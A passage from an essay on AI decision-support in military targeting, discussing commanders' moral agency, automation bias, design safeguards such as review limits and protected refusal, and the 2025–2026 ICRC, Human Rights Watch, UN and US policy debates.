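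If staff who judge for themselves cause fewer deaths than staff who defer to the system, the civilians' claims are already a reason to prefer judgement, and the appeal to operators' dignity is redundant. If they cause more deaths, the safeguard reply fails and operators' dignity has to be weighed against lives. Operators' dignity can decide the matter only when the two arrangements are about equally safe. Suppose both cause eight deaths in 100 strikes, but one lets commanders judge while the other has them sign whatever appears. The commanders' dignity is then a good reason to choose the first.

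A pace that kills civilians can also wrong the commanders who must keep up with it, even when the civilian deaths are reason enough to change the pace. Similarly, if a factory's fumes poison both its workers and the town, the town's illness may be enough to close the factory, but the owner has still wronged the workers. The commanders' complaint affects who deserves an apology and who should escape blame.

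### Knowing what one is doing

Ignorance can deprive people of agency, as the dignity argument says software can. Aristotle held that someone who acts in ignorance of the particular circumstances does not act voluntarily. That fits the reported mistake at Minab. If someone had passed on the analyst's note, the staff would have had a moral decision to make, or more likely an obvious reason to stop. On this view, good decision support increases moral agency, because people need to know what they are doing to choose well.

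This holds for the four tools that Lewis and Ilachinski propose. An alert that three children have walked into the yard increases the commander's agency, because it provides a relevant fact and leaves the decision open. It may also make the job more painful, since a commander who knows about the children cannot later plead ignorance.

The claim also holds for some recommendation systems. In Version B, a commander who reads the system's reasons may learn that the only road to the hospital runs past the house. The reasons increase the commander's agency here, but the word "proportionate" at the top of the page adds nothing to what the commander knows about the house.

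It fails when the software removes alternatives before the commander considers them. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines aircraft with only minutes of fuel left and a screen full of buildings, one of which the AI highlights.

Decision-support tools can also give false reassurance. Pfaff describes software in Iraq that used records of past attacks to recommend the safest routes for convoys. It chose a road that troops had stopped using because it was so dangerous. The road looked safe because, with no convoys on it, there had been no recent attacks, and soldiers died there. A tool that detects civilians could mislead in the same way if its users take the absence of an alert to mean that a house is empty, when the camera cannot see into the back rooms. Users are better informed only if they also know which areas the sensors did not cover.

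Information increases people's agency when they still have time to make the decision it concerns. But even a system that only supplies information, as in Version A, can reduce agency if it supplies 300 possible targets a day to a staff that can examine 16.

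## Tools, procedures and rules that leave room for judgement

If a staff can examine 16 targets a day and receives 300, the army needs fewer targets or many more people to have time to check them all. Time is one of five things commanders need to exercise moral agency over an attack. They must also understand the system's output, have real alternatives, be able to refuse without penalty, and know the likely and actual effects of their decisions.

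These conditions make judgement possible but do not guarantee it, since a commander who has all five can still sign without thinking. But if superiors withhold any one of them, they have little right to treat the signature as proof that somebody judged the attack.

### A human in the loop

Many policies require only a "human in the loop", meaning that no attack happens until a person approves it. Version C meets this requirement because the commander signs every order. But the commander may sign without understanding what the 0.87 means, opening the file, seeing any option except an attack, or feeling able to refuse, and may never learn who died.

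In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar argues that the debate on autonomous weapons has focused too much on control (whether a person can intervene) and too little on judgement (whether that person can work out if the attack is lawful). Villar believes systems that only display information leave room for judgement, but systems that generate target profiles do not, because operators never see the context that gives the data meaning. This is too strong, since the commander in Version B can still examine the evidence behind a recommendation. Operators lose the context when they cannot see the evidence or have no time to read it, which can happen with either kind of system.

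The red line in Villar's title was set by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models. In February 2026 Anthropic declined to let its models be part of fully autonomous weapons, which escalated a dispute with the US Department of Defense. This line does not restrict decision support. Human Rights Watch cites reports that US forces used Claude within Maven to identify priority targets in Iran and help select munitions. The line would permit all three versions of the house example, because a person gives the order in each.

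### Understanding the output

Commanders need to know what a figure such as 0.87 refers to, how old the evidence is, whether anyone has tested the system in a town like the one where they are operating, and what new fact would change the answer. They do not need to know how the model works internally. In its 2025 submission to the UN, the ICRC asks developers to show users how current each dataset is and how much weight the system gives it. It also wants users to be able to challenge an output and to know if developers have tested the system only in simulations.

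Explanations from the system can make misplaced trust worse, even though they seem an obvious solution to it. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked people to classify product reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test with the help of an AI that was about as accurate as they were. When the AI gave explanations, people were more likely to accept its answers, whether right or wrong.

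A likely reason is that people take an explanation as a sign of competence, and checking it is hard work. Explanations also tend to support only one answer. A system that wrongly identifies the house as a meeting place might list parked cars, late visitors and a burst of phone calls. All of that could be true and also fit a family preparing for a wedding.

Showing how uncertain the system is may help. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions with a language model's help. When the model used phrases like the one in the title, people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. But Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust a model but did not improve their decisions. They suggest that people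 also need knowledge that the model lacks. A commander who sees a score of 0.55 knows to be careful, but can do little without another source of information about the house.

The screen could also show the evidence against an identification. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a design that presents the evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one. People made more accurate decisions with this design than with a recommendation and relied on the model less, although they were slightly more likely to ignore the model when it was right. For the house, the screen would have one column for "meeting place" and another for "family home", and the report that the enemy had moved its meetings would appear in the second. The experiments used low-stakes civilian tasks, so they support trying such designs in targeting but do not show that the designs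 would work there.

### Time to decide

The simplest way to protect time for judgement is to limit how many recommendations a team may decide in a shift. In Version C, ten recommendations an hour add up to 80 in an eight-hour shift, and one team can properly examine 16 of them. Under a limit of 16, the other 64 would wait, and nobody could attack those houses until a team had examined the recommendations. Superiors who wanted all 80 decided in one shift would have to provide five teams.

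American medical laboratories already work under a limit of this kind. In the 1980s journalists revealed that overworked technicians were missing signs of cancer in cervical smears, and Congress tightened the law in 1988. Federal rules now allow a technician to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which allows just under five minutes per slide. The rules also forbid laboratories from using the maximum as a performance target. An army would need the same provision, or its limit of 16 could soon become a quota.

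Some evidence suggests that working faster causes errors. Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) had five radiologists read abdominal scans at their normal pace and at about twice that pace. The rate of major misses rose from 10 to 27 per cent. This small pilot study tested how well people notice things, not their moral judgement. But a commander who misses a note about a clinic next to the target cannot weigh the lives of its patients.

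A strict limit is unsuitable when troops are under fire and need help within minutes. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, a 2023 chapter from the Dutch research organisation TNO, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues distinguish *prior control*, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from *realtime control*, which they exercise when it does. Prior control allows more time to think but relies on less accurate information about the situation. They recommend making moral decisions as early as possible and leaving room for last-minute changes.

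In the house example, the staff could spend the morning discussing how much civilian harm the enemy commander's death might justify, and which developments would change their minds. In the evening, the commander on duty would only have to check whether any of those developments had occurred. This saves time when time is short, but it works badly if something happens that nobody anticipated.

The ICRC similarly recommends "tactical patience", which can mean slowing down at certain points to leave time for deliberation. An officer might object that war does not allow this. Human Rights Watch argues that a force that chooses a faster method of attack cannot use the resulting time pressure to excuse a failure to take precautions, but this answers the objection only when the force sets its own pace.

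### Real alternatives

A screen with only "approve" and "reject" buttons often offers a poor choice. Van Diggelen and colleagues retell a case described by an American colonel who fought in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters were shooting from the roof of a small apartment building, and nobody knew whether families were inside. The soldiers could destroy the building with artillery or an air strike, approach it and aim at the fighters directly, or withdraw. If software had offered only the air strike, a commander who pressed "reject" would have protected any families inside without being shown a way to stop the shooting. A better design would include the other two options, and perhaps the option to wait and look again.

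When a system only supplies information, the staff have to think of the options themselves. This may make people feel more responsible without changing what they decide, as in the small Belgian experiment with cadets. The system still determines which houses the staff hear about.

Armies can also have commanders record their own view before they see the recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, along with two other ways of making people think before accepting advice. Their 199 participants chose ingredients to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. People followed wrong advice less often under these designs than when they simply received advice with an explanation, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. An army that lets users choose the most convenient design may therefore end up with one that is less effective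 at preventing them from following wrong advice.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) found in *Who Goes First?* that veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. This is a drawback of recording a finding first, because committing to an answer seems to make people hold on to it without necessarily helping them judge well.

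Recording a view first does not always make people keep to it. Participants who received a robot's random advice about whom to kill had answered first, but they often changed their answers when the robot disagreed. Recording a view first will probably work best when people can look at the evidence again, which those participants could not do.

A commander could write down a provisional decision and the main reason for it before opening the recommendation, and then note which fact or argument prompted any change. A reason such as "there is a second exit, so a smaller bomb may fail" would count, but "the system rates the strike as proportionate" would not. The notes would take a few minutes, and an inquiry could learn much more from them than from a signature. In Version C, however, a commander with six minutes per house would soon write the same sentence every time.

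### Refusal without penalty

Commanders may be free to reject a recommendation and still be punished for it later with a bad report or a missed promotion. English jurors once faced a similar problem. In 1670 a court fined jurors for acquitting two Quakers, William Penn and William Mead, and jailed those who would not pay. One of them, Edward Bushell, challenged his imprisonment. The Court of Common Pleas ruled that judges could not punish jurors for their verdicts, which made the jurors' existing power to acquit much more useful.

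An army could protect commanders who reject a system's recommendations by keeping rejection rates out of promotion decisions. It could also require as many clicks and as much written explanation for approval as for rejection. The protection should cover rejections made honestly and for a reason. A commander who rejects everything to finish early while a platoon waits for support has neglected a duty, and has no claim to the protection from punishment that jurors have for their verdicts.

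Formal protection for people who reject a recommendation may not be enough if their colleagues never see anyone do it. In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram ordered volunteers to give a stranger what they were told were increasingly severe electric shocks. When volunteers were alone with the experimenter, 14 out of 40 refused to continue to the end. When two supposed fellow volunteers, secretly working for Milgram, refused first, 36 out of 40 did. Critics doubt that all the volunteers believed the shocks were real, and a laboratory differs from a military headquarters. Still, the large difference suggests that commanders would find it easier to reject a recommendation if they had seen respected colleagues do so and keep their careers. Training exercises could include some recommendations that should be rejected, and instructors could praise those who reject them.

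### Knowledge of the consequences

Before an attack, commanders need a forecast that includes indirect harm, and afterwards they need to learn what happened. But in a large headquarters, the combat assessment may go to the planners of the next operation and never reach the person who approved the last one. The ICRC recommends reviews that examine how reliable the system's output was, how users responded to it, and what happened to civilians. It also wants armed forces to be able to suspend a system until developers have corrected and retested it.

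*The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined the results of hundreds of comparisons and found that feedback improved performance on average but made it worse in more than a third of cases.

Feedback about attacks could mislead commanders through *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), students read about medical and other decisions and rated the same decision more highly when it had a good result. In targeting, a commander who recklessly bombed a house might win praise if it turned out to be full of enemy officers, while one who checked everything might look careless after killing a family that nobody could have detected. Reviewers could reduce this bias by assessing the file as the commander saw it, and only then learning the outcome.

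The second problem is that commanders mostly learn the results of attacks they approve. Soldiers may search a house after bombing it, but they seldom find out who was inside a house they spared, so a commander who wrongly rejects a sound recommendation may never hear of it. Staff could use later intelligence to follow up a random sample of rejected nominations, which would show whether commanders were too cautious as well as too ready to attack.

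### Proposals and policies in late 2026

The ICRC's submission is the most practical of the international proposals. Under its 16 recommendations, armed forces would first consider whether a task is suitable for a decision-support system. The recommendations also include measures on understanding, time and feedback, but none would stop a superior from punishing a user for rejecting an output.

Human Rights Watch went further in June 2026, when it joined the campaign Stop Killer Robots in calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". Before lifting it, states would have to keep the speed and scale of operations within users' cognitive capacities, make sure that decisions about life and death are not automated in practice, and require systems to be predictable and explainable.

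The moratorium would rule out Version C, and probably Version A, because the staff there rely on the system to identify the house. It is less clear whether it would cover an alert that children have entered the yard, since that is a reason to call off an attack rather than to carry one out. The ICRC would allow all these uses under suitable conditions. Its approach preserves any gains in accuracy, but depends on armed forces observing conditions that slow them down.

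The United Nations General Assembly voted 167 to 5 in late 2025 to hold informal exchanges on military AI, with the United States, Russia and Israel among those opposed. The exchanges took place in Geneva in June 2026. According to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, the United States did not attend. Participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure, and participants agreed on little except that further talks would be useful. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) suggests that the exchanges could grow into a permanent forum, but that the great powers' reluctance will probably make this difficult.

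States are addressing autonomous weapons separately, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the treaty's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate binding rules, because the United States, Russia and other military powers objected. A group of government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide later whether to make it binding. The ICRC said it regretted the outcome. Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover decision-support systems.

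The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) cover decision support, but they produce only voluntary commitments. In the *Blueprint for Action* adopted in Seoul in 2024, states agreed that responsibility and accountability can never pass to machines. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, endorsed its declaration, and that the United States and China did not. Human Rights Watch criticises such initiatives for abstract language about "responsibility" that may obscure states' existing duties.

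US policy combines older commitments to human judgement with a newer emphasis on speed. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not cover software that only advises. In the Political Declaration the United States launched that year, states undertook to train personnel to make judgements suited to the context and to guard against automation bias. Human Rights Watch cites the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, *Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance*, as an example of states treating the adoption of AI as an imperative.

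These texts differ in how they describe the people who make the decisions:

| Text | Main concern | Role of personnel |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC submission | Life, liberty and dignity of people affected by war | Judge whether attacks are lawful and answer for them |
| Human Rights Watch briefing | Protection of civilians and human rights | Deliberate, at a pace within their cognitive capacities |
| REAIM *Blueprint* | Responsible use of military AI | Remain responsible and accountable |
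| US-led Political Declaration | Responsible use within a chain of command | Make informed judgements after suitable training |
| van Diggelen and colleagues | Meaningful human control | Act as moral agents and make all moral decisions |

Only the last of these, a design framework by researchers, explicitly gives personnel the role of moral agents. Even so, it aims to keep humans in control and does not claim that people are wronged when they lose that role. The ICRC uses "dignity" to mean the dignity of the people affected by military decisions. Human Rights Watch includes dignity in a general list of human rights and does not connect it with operators. In an address to the UN Security Council on 24 November, the president of the ICRC also opposed any weapon, technology or method of war that would put hostilities beyond the limits of human control.

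This focus may explain why the proposals contain so much about training and so little about penalties for refusal. An army can reasonably concentrate on making its personnel a more reliable safeguard for civilians if that is the only reason they matter. But if personnel also have a claim of their own, they should be able to invoke it. For example, a commander in Version C could formally declare that there had been no time to judge a nomination, and superiors would then have to withdraw it or give it to someone with enough time.
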